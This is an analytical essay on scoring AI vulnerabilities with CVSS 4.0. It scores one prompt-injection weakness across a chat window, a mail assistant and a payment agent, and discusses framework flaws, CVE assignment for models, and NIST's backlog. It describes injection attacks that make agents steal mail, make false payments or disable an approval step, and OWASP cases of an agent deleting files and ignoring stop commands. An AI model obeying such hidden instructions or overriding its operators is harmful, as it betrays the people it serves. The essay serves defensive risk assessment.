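The Consumer Implementation Guide adds one control after another to the example flaw. The calculator reproduces every score that FIRST prints for these vectors, but several of the labels are wrong:

| Control | Values that differ from the Base vector | Score | Problem with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | MAV:A | 8.7 | None |
| Intrusion prevention system | MAV:A, MAC:H | 7.7 | Omits the firewall |
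| Device runs only at certain times | MAV:A, MAC:H, MAT:P | 7.7 | Suggests a fall from 9.3, but the new control changes nothing |
| Access for administrators only | MAV:A, MAC:H, MAT:P, MPR:H | 7.3 | Gives the old value as Low, but it was None |
| The same, with threat information | As above, with E:P | 6.4 | "Unproven", but E:P means public exploit code |
| Checking documents in a sandbox | MAV:A, MAC:H, MPR:H, MUI:A | 5.4 | Gives the old value as Passive, but it was None |
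| The same, with no known exploit | As above, with E:U | 2.0 | "Unproven" should be "Unreported" |

The most misleading label is the one on the intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic that matches known attacks. By itself, the system would lower the score only from 9.3 to 9.2, but after the firewall it lowers the score from 8.7 to 7.7. A control's effect on the CVSS score therefore depends on what else is in place.

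Limiting when the device runs does not change the score because Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements share a group with only two levels, and the intrusion prevention system has already moved the vector to the lower one. FIRST wanted every metric change to move the score by at least 0.1, but qualified this in its specification with "where possible".

For the row that scores 6.4, the vector is probably right and the label wrong, because the accompanying text mentions a public proof of concept. If nobody had published an exploit, the score would be 4.4.

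Further controls on the device's own data and services lower the score. Starting from 5.4, encryption that reduces the confidentiality impact to Low gives 4.6, and a read-only file system that does the same for integrity gives 4.4. When spare capacity also reduces the availability impact to Low, the score falls to 1.0 because no High impact remains, or to 0.1 if there is no known exploit. In another slip, FIRST repeats the encryption vector for a read-only file system with no known exploit, so the printed vector records no change to integrity.

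The example is also hard to believe as a description of one device. The attack needs no help from a user, so a sandbox for documents would not stop it. FIRST borrowed the controls from different cases, including flaws in the software-building tool Jenkins and Microsoft's PowerShell. The numbers show how the formula behaves, but an operator should not expect every control to apply to the same flaw.

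The User Guide contains mistakes. In its firewall example, the score for a flaw in MySQL falls from 5.1 to 4.9, but the current table gives 5.3 and 5.1. In its stolen-password example, the vector records a loss of availability, although the text describes a loss of confidentiality. Anyone who reuses an official example should run the vector through a calculator and compare each value with the description.

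### When local facts raise the score

FIRST mostly presents Modified metrics as a way to record protections, but it also allows customers to record conditions worse than the vendor assumed. In its example, a vendor rates Privileges Required as High because only administrators can normally use a function, but one customer's installation gives everyone administrator rights. If the rest of the vector matches the example above, the customer's correction raises the score from 8.6 to 9.3. A company that gives a mail assistant broader permissions than its vendor expected could raise the impact metrics in the same way.

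Safety can have a larger effect. A flaw that let a remote attacker with no account alter a small amount of data, and do no other damage, would score 6.9 (Medium). If the altered data could injure someone, setting MSI to Safety would raise the score to 8.9, the top of the High band. The same setting would raise the network device flaw's score from 9.3 to 10.0.

The security requirements affect the score much less than their definitions suggest. The Consumer Implementation Guide mentions the screens that display a cafeteria's menu, where all three requirements might be Low because staff can ask what is for lunch. If the example flaw affected such a screen, these settings would lower its score only from 9.3 to 8.9, and an operator who relied on them would still have the screen near the top of the repair list.

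For many agents, the requirements would not change the score, because they affect it only if at least one impact on the vulnerable system is High. If an agent causes damage only in separate payment or mail systems, the operator would have to adjust the modified impacts on subsequent systems instead.

### Checking controls and deciding what counts as one

FIRST recommends validating a control before using it to change a score. For an intrusion prevention system, this means confirming that it has a working signature for the flaw, or testing it by hand. For a mail assistant with a list of approved recipients, the equivalent would be trying to send a message to someone who isn't on the list.

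FIRST does not list which control justifies which change in value. The guide says that neither it nor the standard draws "a hard line between intrinsic context and mitigated context". Each organisation decides how to interpret its own protections, perhaps with an auditor. In the firewall case, FIRST suggests documenting the change and possibly having a manager sign it off. The reasons for a score are as important as the score itself, because two companies with the same firewall could record different vectors and both follow the standard.

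The same ambiguity affects AI products. Suppose one vendor sells a mail assistant that can only write drafts, and another sells one that can also send mail. If an operator turns off sending in the second, the two assistants can do the same damage. The first vendor can include the restriction in its Base score, but the second has to allow for customers who leave sending on. Anyone comparing only the published scores would think the second assistant was more dangerous, although the operator could use Modified metrics to give both the same final score.

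## One prompt-injection weakness scored in three products

The chat window, the mail assistant and the payment agent run the same model, which follows instructions hidden in text it reads. Their CVSS scores for this weakness range from Medium to Critical. The comparison assumes that the model follows every hidden instruction it reads and that no filter blocks it. A user pastes a supplier's brochure into the chat window and asks for a summary. The mail assistant's owner asks it to summarise new mail, and it can send replies without approval. The payment agent opens invoices as they arrive, runs code with full control of a server, and pays from the company's account.

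| Part of the vector | Chat window | Mail assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attack works | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:A | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N |
| Harm to the vulnerable system | VC:N/VI:L/VA:N | VC:H/VI:L/VA:N | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H |
| Harm to subsequent systems | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | SC:N/SI:H/SA:N |
| Score | 5.1 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | 9.9 (Critical) |

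The full vector for each product is the prefix CVSS:4.0 followed by the three parts in its column, joined by slashes. The scores come from the lookup table in Debian's *constants4.py* and the steps in Debian's *cvss4.py*, a Python version of the FIRST and Red Hat calculator. For example, the agent's vector belongs to a set that scores 10.0. It is not the most severe vector in that set, because the attack harms the payment service's integrity but not its confidentiality or availability. It is therefore four of a possible five steps down towards a set that scores 9.3. Four-fifths of the 0.7-point gap is 0.56. The calculator averages this with zeros for the other four groups, which gives 0.11. Subtracting that from 10.0 gives 9.89, which rounds to 9.9.

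| Metric | Chat window | Mail assistant | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | Network: the hosted service receives the text over the internet | Network: the assistant fetches the message itself | Network: the agent fetches the invoice itself |
| AC | Low: there is no defence to get round | Low: same reason | Low: same reason |
| AT | None: the model always follows the instruction | None: same reason | None: same reason |
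| PR | None: anyone can write a brochure | None: anyone can email the owner | None: anyone can send an invoice |
| UI | Active: the user pastes in the brochure | Passive: the owner asks for a summary | None: the agent starts by itself |
| VC | None: the attacker receives nothing | High: the attacker chooses which mail to steal | High: the code can read every file on the server |
| VI | Low: one summary is misleading | Low: the attacker can send false replies but not change stored mail | High: the code can change every file |
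| VA | None: the service keeps running | None: the mailbox keeps working | High: the code can shut down the server |
| SC | None: no other system is involved | None: the mailbox counts as part of the assistant | None: the tool can pay but not read account records |
| SI | None: no other system is involved | None: same reason as SC | High: the attacker can make false payments |
| SA | None: no other system is involved | None: same reason as SC | None: the payment service keeps running |

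Several of these values are debatable, and some of the alternatives would change the score a lot.

### Network attacks and user interaction

Network is the better choice for the mail assistant because the assistant collects the email through its own connection. FIRST's User Guide also recommends Network or Adjacent when an attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if it starts locally, and this attack needs one to send the stolen contract out by email. An assessor could still choose Local, arguing that the mail server receives the message and the assistant only reads it afterwards. That would lower the assistant's score from 7.1 to 6.9 and its rating from High to Medium.

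Published records give prompt-injection flaws both Network and Local attack vectors. The Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompt injection covers a flaw in MoviePilot, a media-library manager whose agent reads web pages and torrent descriptions and can run commands. That flaw's attack vector is Network, and its score is 8.7. Another record covers a flaw in Eclipse Theia, a platform for code editors, that let an attacker hide instructions in the file names of a project the user opened. Its attack vector is Local, and its score is 8.4. MoviePilot fetches the hostile text itself, while Theia's user has to bring it onto the computer, though the attacker may be equally far away in both cases.

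Asking for a summary counts as user interaction. For the mail assistant, this interaction is Passive because the owner does something ordinary without overriding any protection. FIRST's specification gives a similar example, in which someone visits a website that an attacker has altered. Pasting a particular brochure into a chat window is closer to the specification's example of Active interaction, submitting a particular string to a web application. If the mail assistant handled messages as they arrived, its User Interaction value would be None and its score would rise to 8.8.

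An approval step justifies setting User Interaction to Active only if the attack can't bypass it. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools required a person's approval before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could switch that requirement off. Amazon set User Interaction to None and scored the flaw 9.2.

### Where the vulnerable system ends

The harder question is whether the mailbox and the payment service are part of the vulnerable system or subsequent systems. The closest example in the User Guide is SQL injection, where shared credentials make the application and its database one system. The mail assistant similarly uses its owner's credentials to work in their mailbox, so harm to the mailbox should be scored under VC and VI.

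The same reasoning could put the payment service inside the agent's system, since the agent holds valid credentials for it too. This would fit another of the guide's examples, in which there is no subsequent impact if the application already has a legitimate path to the shared resource. But a bank's payment service has its own function and security policies and serves other customers, which are reasons to treat it as a separate system.

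FIRST's glossary defines a subsequent system as one whose security policy the attack violates. A forged invoice violates the bank's policy if the bank accepts only payments the company has authorised, but not if it accepts any payment with valid credentials. The agent's vector is based on the stricter policy. Under the looser one, the false payments would be part of VI, which is already High, and the score would be 9.3 instead of 9.9.

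This choice matters more for an agent that can pay invoices but can't run code or read private files. Its score is 8.7 if the payment service is inside the vulnerable system and 7.7 if it is outside, although the attacker can steal the same amount either way.

Context7 supplies software documentation to coding agents. Attackers could put instructions in that documentation that made a connected agent steal passwords and delete files on a developer's computer. VulnCheck, the security company that published the record, assigned all three High impacts to subsequent systems and scored the flaw 6.4. Assigning them to the vulnerable system would give 8.6. The same record also includes VulnCheck's score under the older CVSS 3.1, which is 9.0. A company that sorts its repairs by score could put this flaw near the top or in the middle of its list, depending on which score it uses.

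People who score flaws regularly also struggle with this boundary. In *Subsequent system impact/changed scope in CVSS calculation for security advisories*, a forum post about XWiki's advisories, a contributor to the wiki software reports difficulty filling in the subsequent-system metrics. The contributor asks how a flaw in a web page can harm the browser, which FIRST treats as a subsequent system, when browsers keep websites strictly apart.

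### How far to follow the consequences

The mail assistant's vector covers only the stolen mail, because an assessor can't be confident that the theft will lead to further harm. The mailbox may, for example, contain password-reset messages that let the attacker into the owner's bank account. An assessor who knew that the assistant managed password resets for a company's staff could justify adding subsequent impacts.

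If an attack depends on a second flaw, the User Guide treats the two as a chain. Its example combines a remote flaw that does little damage, scored 5.3, with a local flaw that gives complete control of the machine, scored 8.5. The chained vector takes the easier route from the first and the greater harm from the second, and scores 8.7. The same method would suit an agent whose code runs in a sandbox, where prompt injection might give an attacker control of the sandbox only and a separate bug might let the code escape. The assessor should publish each flaw's score alongside the chain's, because fixing either flaw would break the chain.

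In the chat window, it is unclear whether the attack has any impact that CVSS covers. The specification describes integrity as the "trustworthiness and veracity of information", which supports a Low impact for a misleading summary. But it also refers to unauthorised changes to system data, and an assessor could argue that no stored data has changed. With no impact, the score would be 0.0, which FIRST's glossary doesn't allow for an affected system, meaning one whose user or operator has to take some action about the flaw. If the chat service's operator needs to do anything about hidden instructions, Low is the more consistent choice.

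The scores also depend on the assumption that the model always follows the instruction. An assessor might set Attack Requirements to Present if the model follows it only occasionally, or Attack Complexity to High if the developer has trained the model to resist such instructions. Either change, or both together, would lower the chat window's score by three points, from 5.1 to 2.1, but the agent's by only half a point, from 9.9 to 9.4. The mail assistant's score would fall from 7.1 to 6.0.

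### Changing one permission at a time

Each row below makes one change to the original mail assistant or agent.

| Product | Change | New values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant (7.1) | Can no longer send anything out | VC:N | 5.3 |
| | Owner approves each message | UI:A | 7.0 |
| | Handles mail as it arrives | UI:N | 8.8 |
| | Can edit and delete stored mail | VI:H | 8.6 |
| | Can also read archived mail | None | 7.1 |
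| | Can make payments | SI:H | 8.3 |
| Payment agent (9.9) | Can no longer make payments | SI:N | 9.3 |
| | Can no longer run code | VC:N, VI:N, VA:N | 7.7 |
| | Someone approves each action | UI:A | 9.2 |
| | Code can no longer shut down the server | VA:N | 9.9 |

Taking away the mail assistant's ability to send lowers the score by 1.8 points, while requiring approval for each message lowers it by only 0.1. Approval has little effect here because the calculator groups Passive and Active interaction together and separates both sharply from None. It would lower the score much more, from 8.8 to 7.0, for an assistant that handled mail as it arrived. For the original assistant, a reduction of 0.1 is about right if the owner approves everything without looking, but far too small if the owner reads every draft carefully.

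Access to archived mail doesn't change the score because the confidentiality impact is already High, even though the attacker could steal ten years of correspondence instead of one month's. A lower payment limit changes the agent's score only if the assessor rates the smaller loss as a Low impact, in which case the score is 9.3.

### Lowering a worst case and raising a mild one

The vendor's Base score may not describe the product a customer runs. If the vendor scored the payment agent but a customer uses the model only in a chat window, the customer can correct the score with Modified metrics, as the table shows when read from top to bottom. A customer with the payment agent would reverse those corrections if the vendor had scored the chat window.

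| Deployment | Value that changes on the way down | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | None | 9.9 |
| No payment tool | MSI:N | 9.3 |
| No way to shut down a server | MVA:N | 9.3 |
| No access to private data | MVC:N | 8.7 |
| Can alter only its own summary | MVI:L | 6.9 |
| A user has to paste in the text | MUI:A | 5.1 |

The starting and final scores are the same in either order, but how much each change moves the score depends on which changes come before it. The last change lowers the score by 1.8 points here but would lower it by only 0.7 if the customer made it first.

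If customers don't correct the vendor's score, a chat-window operator who sees 9.9 may waste a weekend on a minor problem, while an agent's operator who sees 5.1 may leave a critical one unfixed for months. If the vendor decided that a misleading summary had no impact, it might not publish a score, and the agent's operator would have nothing to correct.

### Supplemental metrics for the payment agent

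The maker of the agent could add these values to its vector:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Negligible | False payments and damaged files on this server wouldn't injure anyone |
| Automatable | Yes | An attacker can send the same invoice to many companies |
| Recovery | User | Someone has to restore the server |
| Value Density | Concentrated | One success reaches a company's server and payment account |
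| Vulnerability Response Effort | Low | The operator can switch off the tools |
| Provider Urgency | Red | Customers should act immediately |

The vector would then end in S:N/AU:Y/R:U/V:C/RE:L/U:Red, and the score would still be 9.9.

The strongest argument for answering Yes to Automatable is FIRST's rule of thumb that the answer is normally Yes if an attacker without an account can run code remotely. But FIRST also asks for an argument or demonstration that the attacker can automate all four steps: finding targets, preparing the attack, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. Invoice addresses are often public, and a general instruction doesn't need to be tailored to each company. The case for exploitation is the weakest, because FIRST accepts No if a default defence makes exploitation unreliable, and training the model to resist injection might count as such a defence.

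The US cybersecurity agency CISA answers the same question for CVE records, as part of a decision-tree method called SSVC. It answered Yes for nnU-Net, medical-imaging software whose developers had connected an agent to their GitHub page. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue (a bug report or request). CISA answered No for Context7, where the attack could not proceed until a developer's agent requested documentation.

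FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide describes Automatable flaws as potentially "wormable", but an attack can be automatic without spreading itself. A payment-only agent could receive thousands of forged invoices and forward none. The agent in this example can run code, so it might be able to send the invoice to other companies. The mail assistant could spread hostile text just by sending replies.

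Recovery covers only the service, so a payment that nobody can reverse does not justify the value Irrecoverable. The maker would have to mention the lost money in the advisory's text.

Value Density depends partly on who runs the system. The mail assistant would normally be rated Diffuse, like other personal email accounts, while systems maintained by professional operators tend to be Concentrated. The rating also depends on how useful the data is, so an assistant for a company's merger lawyers could be rated Concentrated even though it has only one user's mail.

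Response Effort is Low even if the developer has to retrain the model, because FIRST bases it on the quickest available response. Retraining could take months, but an operator can disable the payment and code tools in minutes. The rating doesn't reflect the resulting disruption, since the company would have to pay its invoices by hand until a better fix was available. If the operator could not disable the tools separately, Moderate or High might be more accurate.

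Companies in the supply chain may assign different Provider Urgency values to the same flaw. The agent's maker could choose Red while the model's developer chooses Clear, the lowest value. FIRST warns that a supplier may choose Clear because it no longer supports the product, even though the flaw is no less urgent for its customers. A developer that has retired a model might do the same while other companies' agents still run it.

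### Autonomy and harmful content

None of these metrics, including User Interaction, measures autonomy itself. An agent that stops after one action gets the same vector as one that works unsupervised all night if both need no help from a user and can reach the same systems, even though the second may do far more damage before anyone notices.

A CVSS score also requires an attacker, which FIRST's glossary defines as a human. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, describes an agent that is told to clear a cache and deletes the computer's root directory. An assessor could score the flaw if an attacker's hidden text caused the deletion, but if the agent misunderstood its owner, there would be no exploit to score, even though the damage would be the same. OWASP also describes a trading agent that misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop.

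FIRST lets other organisations add metrics for factors CVSS leaves out, provided they put the metrics in a new group and don't change the existing definitions or formulas. The new metrics may adjust the score, which must stay between 0 and 10. OWASP's AIVSS adds agent characteristics to a CVSS score.

Harmful content is even harder to score. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, an article from the bug-bounty company Intigriti, separates AI security from AI safety. Security covers a system's data, capabilities and the actions it can take. In the article's example, prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot look up another customer's order, a breach of confidentiality that CVSS can score. But if a user persuades a chatbot to write instructions for making a poison, no system has lost confidentiality, integrity or availability, so all six impacts are None and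 the score is 0.0.

CVSS scores dangerous medical advice only when it results from a vulnerability. Suppose a hospital uses the chat window and a hostile document makes the model recommend a dangerous dose. The hospital could set Modified Subsequent System Integrity to Safety, which would raise the score from 5.1 to 7.8. If the model recommended the same dose through an ordinary error, the patient would be in just as much danger, but there would be no vulnerability to score.

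## Scoring a base model or framework before its uses are known

The scores for the chat window, the mail assistant and the payment agent depended on knowing what each product could do. The developer of a model or framework often has to rate a flaw without knowing that. FIRST's User Guide has a rule for software libraries, which raise a similar problem, but none for models. A library is a package of functions that other programs can call, and its developers may never find out which programs use it.

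### The rule for software libraries

In section 3.9 of the guide, FIRST tells assessors to score a flaw in a library for the reasonable worst case and, where possible, to state their assumptions. Anyone assessing a product that contains the library must then score the flaw again for that product.

FIRST's example is a library that converts images. Programs that accept images from strangers over a network would reasonably use it, and in the reasonable worst case they would pass those images to the library without checking them. The assessor therefore sets Attack Vector to Network and explains this assumption in the summary. If the library might run with either normal or high privileges, the assessor assumes high privileges.

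FIRST doesn't give a vector for this example. Suppose that a malicious image gives the attacker complete control of everything the library's privileges cover. The library's own vector would then match that of the network device in the earlier firewall example, with the most severe value for every metric except the three for subsequent systems, which are None. The products might score as follows:

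| What the assessor rates | Values that differ from the library's | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The library itself | None | 9.3 |
| A website that runs the library under a restricted account | VC:L, VI:L, VA:L | 6.9 |
| A desktop program that opens only local files | AV:L, UI:P | 8.5 |
| A program that never calls the faulty function | No attack is possible | 0 |

A product also scores 0 if it does not support the mode that triggers the flaw. Its maker can then tell customers, for example in a machine-readable exploitability statement, that they have nothing to fix, even though a scanner would find the vulnerable library in the product. But if the maker never does the second assessment, customers have only the library's score of 9.3.

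Section 3.10 allows more than one Base score for a flaw. In FIRST's example, an older operating system has no defence against an attack, while a newer one has built-in protection that raises Attack Complexity to High. The supplier may publish a score for each, but must state which versions or platforms each score covers and give the full vector for each. A supplier that publishes only one score must use the highest.

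### Which configurations are reasonable

With enough effort, an assessor could find a disastrous way to use almost any library. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS 3.1, the previous version, tells assessors that if an attack needs a particular configuration, they should assume it only if it is reasonable. A configuration is unreasonable if it deliberately makes the target vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or if it conflicts with the documentation, for example by using a setting the vendor says never to use. The guide's definition of "reasonable" includes what most informed people would consider appropriate, ordinary or usual in the circumstances.

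These tests can give different answers for an agent. If the owner of a mail assistant turns off approval for outgoing messages, that could count as disabling a security feature, so the assessor would leave it out of the worst case. But if the vendor advertises unattended operation as a convenience, most informed people would probably call that setup ordinary. The assessor should then include it, and the vendor can't count approval as a protection every customer has.

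### Two framework flaws with a score of 9.3

PyTorch, a software package for building and running neural networks, uses the function torch.load to read saved models from files. Because these files can carry code, PyTorch offers a setting, weights_only=True, that is meant to load the weights safely. The CVE Program's *PyTorch* (2025) record describes a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even with this setting on. According to GitHub's *PyTorch* advisory, PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. The vulnerable configuration was therefore the recommended one, so it was reasonable to assume it when scoring the flaw.

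LangChain is a framework for building agents and other applications on language models. It converts objects in a program's memory into text for storage and later converts the text back. It marks its own objects with the key "lc", but two of its functions failed to neutralise that key in ordinary data, so an attacker who could insert the key could make LangChain treat the data as one of its own objects. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that such an object could read secrets from the program's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys. The CVE Program's record of the same name (2025) gives the flaw's severity score.

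| | PyTorch | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2025-68664 |
| Vulnerable versions | Before 2.6.0 | Before 0.3.81, and from 1.0.0 up to 1.2.4 |
| CVSS version | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Published vector: how the attack works | AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N |
| Published vector: harm | VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N |
| Score | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.3 (Critical) |
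| Assumptions behind the vector | A service accepts model files from strangers and loads them by itself, with access to everything on the machine | Hostile text reaches an application that uses a vulnerable function, and the application has valuable secrets |
| When a product is unaffected | It never loads a file in the faulty mode, or no outsider can supply or alter the files | It uses none of the vulnerable functions on data an outsider can influence |

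The PyTorch record does not list the assumptions behind its score, so a reader has to infer them from the vector. They are a better fit for a website where anyone can upload a model for testing than for a researcher who downloads a file and opens it on a laptop. For the researcher, Attack Vector would be Local and User Interaction Passive, which gives a score of 8.5. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists a second rating of 9.8 under CVSS 3.1, added in May 2025. That rating also assumes an attack over a network with no user interaction, so it is not evidence of whether people normally use PyTorch that way.

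A program that loads files with weights_only=False does not use the faulty mode, so under FIRST's rule this flaw would score 0 there. That score covers only this flaw, and the program may still be in more danger than programs that do use the faulty mode, because with weights_only=False a malicious file can run code without exploiting any bug.

The LangChain advisory is much more useful to product makers, because it lists twelve uses that make an application vulnerable. The list includes version 1 of astream_events, a function that streams events, but not version 2, which the advisory describes as safe. Two mail assistants could therefore run the same release of LangChain and read the same hostile emails, yet only one would leak its access keys. But some listed features, including one that stores message history, call the vulnerable code internally, so a maker may not realise that its product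 uses that code.

The impact also depends on a setting that let LangChain load secrets from the environment. The setting was on by default when the flaw became public, so it was reasonable to assume it was on. An application that had turned it off would not have lost its secrets this way, but an attacker could still have created certain LangChain objects, some of which make network calls or change files. The repaired versions turn the setting off by default.

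The two scores of 9.3 come from different versions of CVSS, so they do not mean the flaws are equally severe. If the stolen secrets count as harm to the application itself, the closest CVSS 4.0 vector for LangChain would score 8.8, which is High rather than Critical.

According to GitHub's advisory, the most common way to exploit the LangChain flaw is through fields in the model's response, which an attacker can control by prompt injection. The score is therefore for a case in which the attacker can hijack the model, so p, the chance that the model follows a hidden instruction, is 1 in the earlier formula. A better-trained model would make the attack less likely to succeed, but LangChain's developers could not know which model their customers would use.

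### How a model differs from a library

A product can use a library without calling its faulty function, but every request to a language model runs the model's weights. A model may follow an instruction hidden in an email using the same weights it uses to summarise that email, so the maker of a mail assistant can't leave out the faulty part.

A product can still score 0 if no attacker can reach the flaw, which might be true of an assistant that reads only documents written by trusted staff. This is harder to establish than the absence of a function call, because a developer can search a program's code for torch.load but has no similar way to find every place where a stranger's text might enter. A trusted employee's report may quote a supplier's email, and a form may let customers type anything in the name field. Someone could also connect a new source of documents later without changing the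 code.

A product can also limit what the model's output can do. Suppose a model sorts incoming letters into five categories, and the software rejects any other answer. At worst, a hidden instruction could make the model misfile a letter. If the sorting is automatic and the assessor rates a misfiled letter as a Low integrity impact, the score is 6.9, even if the attacker fully controls the model.

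The range of possible uses is a bigger problem for a foundation model than for an image library. The library has a narrow job, so an assessor can picture the programs likely to contain it. A foundation model might write poems, control a warehouse or pay invoices. Its developer can't list every use in advance, and can't prevent any of them if it publishes the weights.

### Whether the worst case makes every model flaw critical

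The payment agent in the previous section scored 9.9. If a model's developer treats that agent as the reasonable worst case, every flaw that lets hostile text control the model's actions will get about the same score. Tricks that use white text, a rare language or a very long document would all score 9.9, so the scores would not help the developer decide which to fix first. Success rates would not help much either, since a trick that works only occasionally would still score 9.4.

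Other flaws would score lower, because assuming the worst-case use of a model does not give an attack abilities it lacks. If hostile text can only make a model produce endless output until the product stops responding, the flaw harms availability and scores 8.7. If it can only reveal a system prompt that contains nothing sensitive, the impact on confidentiality is Low and the flaw scores 6.9. The assessor still has to be sure of these limits, because a system prompt that is harmless in one product may contain a password in another.

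The developer might try to exclude the payment agent as unreasonable. FIRST's guidance for CVSS 3.1 would support this if the documentation prohibited letting the model make payments without approval after it has read untrusted text. The worst case might then be an agent that needs approval for every action, which would score 9.2 if nothing else changed. A general warning that the model can make mistakes would not be enough, because it doesn't rule out any particular configuration. The developer would also struggle to call unattended agents unusual if it sells the model for that purpose.

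If documented restrictions on use can lower a flaw's severity score, developers have an incentive to write restrictions that make no customer safer. An assessor should therefore also check whether customers follow them. If a fifth of customers ignore a restriction, it does not describe ordinary use well.

The developer could publish several scores instead of one worst-case score for all these products. It could give 5.1 for a chat window without tools, 7.1 for a mail assistant and 9.9 for an unattended payment agent, with the vector and assumptions for each. This would stretch the rule in Section 3.10, which mentions versions, platforms and operating systems but not types of deployment. But the reason for the rule applies equally well, because the same flaw has different Base values in different deployments. A product maker could start from the closest description and correct it, which is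 easier than starting from a single 9.9.

### Whether models should have CVE identifiers

Scorers also have to decide which component a flaw belongs to. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues that a model is usually the wrong thing to assign a CVE to. It sorts most CVEs proposed for models into flaws in the surrounding software, which should receive the CVE; supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, which supply-chain security should track; and statistical behaviours such as memorising training data, which application developers should limit. For example, NVIDIA would assign the PyTorch flaw to PyTorch because the malicious file exploits the loading software, not the model's predictions.

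NVIDIA suggests asking two questions before anyone assigns a CVE to a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the problem specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it?

NVIDIA thinks the answers are almost always no. If every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection, users learn nothing new from a CVE for one of them. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, a model that someone deliberately backdoored by poisoning its training data, because users can then find and replace a specific weights file.

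NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is less convincing. NVIDIA argues that in SQL injection the database works as designed and the fault lies in the application that passed on the attacker's query. But as David C argues, language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection. The access controls, monitoring and output filters that NVIDIA recommends can reduce the damage or make an attack less likely, but they don't enable the maker of a mail assistant to make the model treat an email purely as data.

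The CVE Program's AI Working Group holds a milder version of NVIDIA's view. By January 2025 its members had surveyed one another on when they would assign CVEs, with "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Board, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products, covering prompt injection and bugs in software that loads models. According to the CVE Board (2025) minutes, the group emphasised that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which leaves room for exceptions. The Board asked for more precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness.

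One published record, listed under the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompt injection, covers a flaw in GitLab, a platform for software projects, that could let an attacker use injected text to steal the contents of a private issue. The record lists the GitLab releases that need updating but assigns nothing to the model. GitLab administrators can act on it, but it would not warn the makers of other products that use the same model.

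Supporters of model-level identifiers want that kind of warning. Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that it is harder to write detection rules, design defences or set repair deadlines when researchers describe the same data-poisoning attack in different terms. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within established systems such as the CVE Program, because critical systems contain these models. Both companies sell security products, but a common name is still needed. If a hidden instruction in a certain format hijacks one release of a model and not the next, every product maker could learn from an identifier which release to avoid. That also meets NVIDIA's second test.

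A flaw in a foundation model takes more evidence to establish than an ordinary bug. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that problems in machine-learning models have to meet a standard of statistical validity. One successful attack shows that the model can fail, but not how often, and a few failed attacks don't show that a repair worked. If a retrained model resists ten test prompts in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. It would have to resist about 300 in a row to bring that limit down to 1%.

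The best candidates for identifiers are backdoored weights and flaws that researchers can reproduce in one release and show to be absent from another. A general tendency to follow hidden instructions fits better under its existing weakness entry. Even when a flaw merits an identifier, the identifier only names it, and the developer still has to choose which deployments to score.

### Deployment conditions in the CVE pilot

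AI is also used to find flaws in ordinary software, sometimes faster than the CVE Program can process them. In 2026 the program set out a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to some of the flaws they discover. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* addresses the same problem of unknown deployments in its guidance, though it does not settle the argument about flaws in models.

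The program recommends that a company record the relevant configurations, who can reach the product, what log-in an attacker needs and what else the attack depends on. It suggests putting these details in the parts of a CVE record meant for configurations or scoring scenarios. A LangChain record written this way could include the setting that loads secrets and the functions that create the risk, so product makers would not need to look for the separate advisory. The program also suggests adding an SSVC analysis.

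The pilot's minimum requirements include a stricter instruction that the company should not assign an identifier when an installation could technically expose a flaw to untrusted input but is not supported by the supplier or has no real security relevance. To help decide this, the program offers questions for the company's AI model, including whether the dangerous environment is "guaranteed or even likely".

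This test goes further than FIRST's guidance on reasonable configurations, which affects only the score. It would keep many theoretical flaws out of the catalogue, but anyone running an unsupported installation would find no warning there. It also suits software with a list of supported configurations better than a model that people can download and connect to anything. If the model's developer supports only chat, for example, a strict reading would exclude a flaw that matters only in agents, even if thousands of people have built agents with the model.

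### Who must supply the missing scores

The US government's National Vulnerability Database used to provide a second severity score for many flaws. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to analyse every new record in detail. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. In 2025, NIST added details such as scores and product lists to almost 42,000 records, 45% more than in any previous year, but it was still falling behind.

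NIST now gives priority to flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems and log-in systems, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). An AI framework could qualify because federal agencies use it, but wide use in private products is not a criterion. Other records still appear in the database, but NIST does not schedule them for analysis. It has also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into this category. Anyone can email NIST to ask for an analysis or a separate score, which it will provide as resources allow.

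The organisation that submits the CVE record is now mainly responsible for scoring the flaw. GitHub submitted the records for both framework flaws and scored each 9.3. If the submitter leaves out the score and the flaw is outside the priority groups, it may have no official score unless someone requests one. A model flaw without a CVE identifier does not enter the database, so the developer's advisory may be the only source of a rating.

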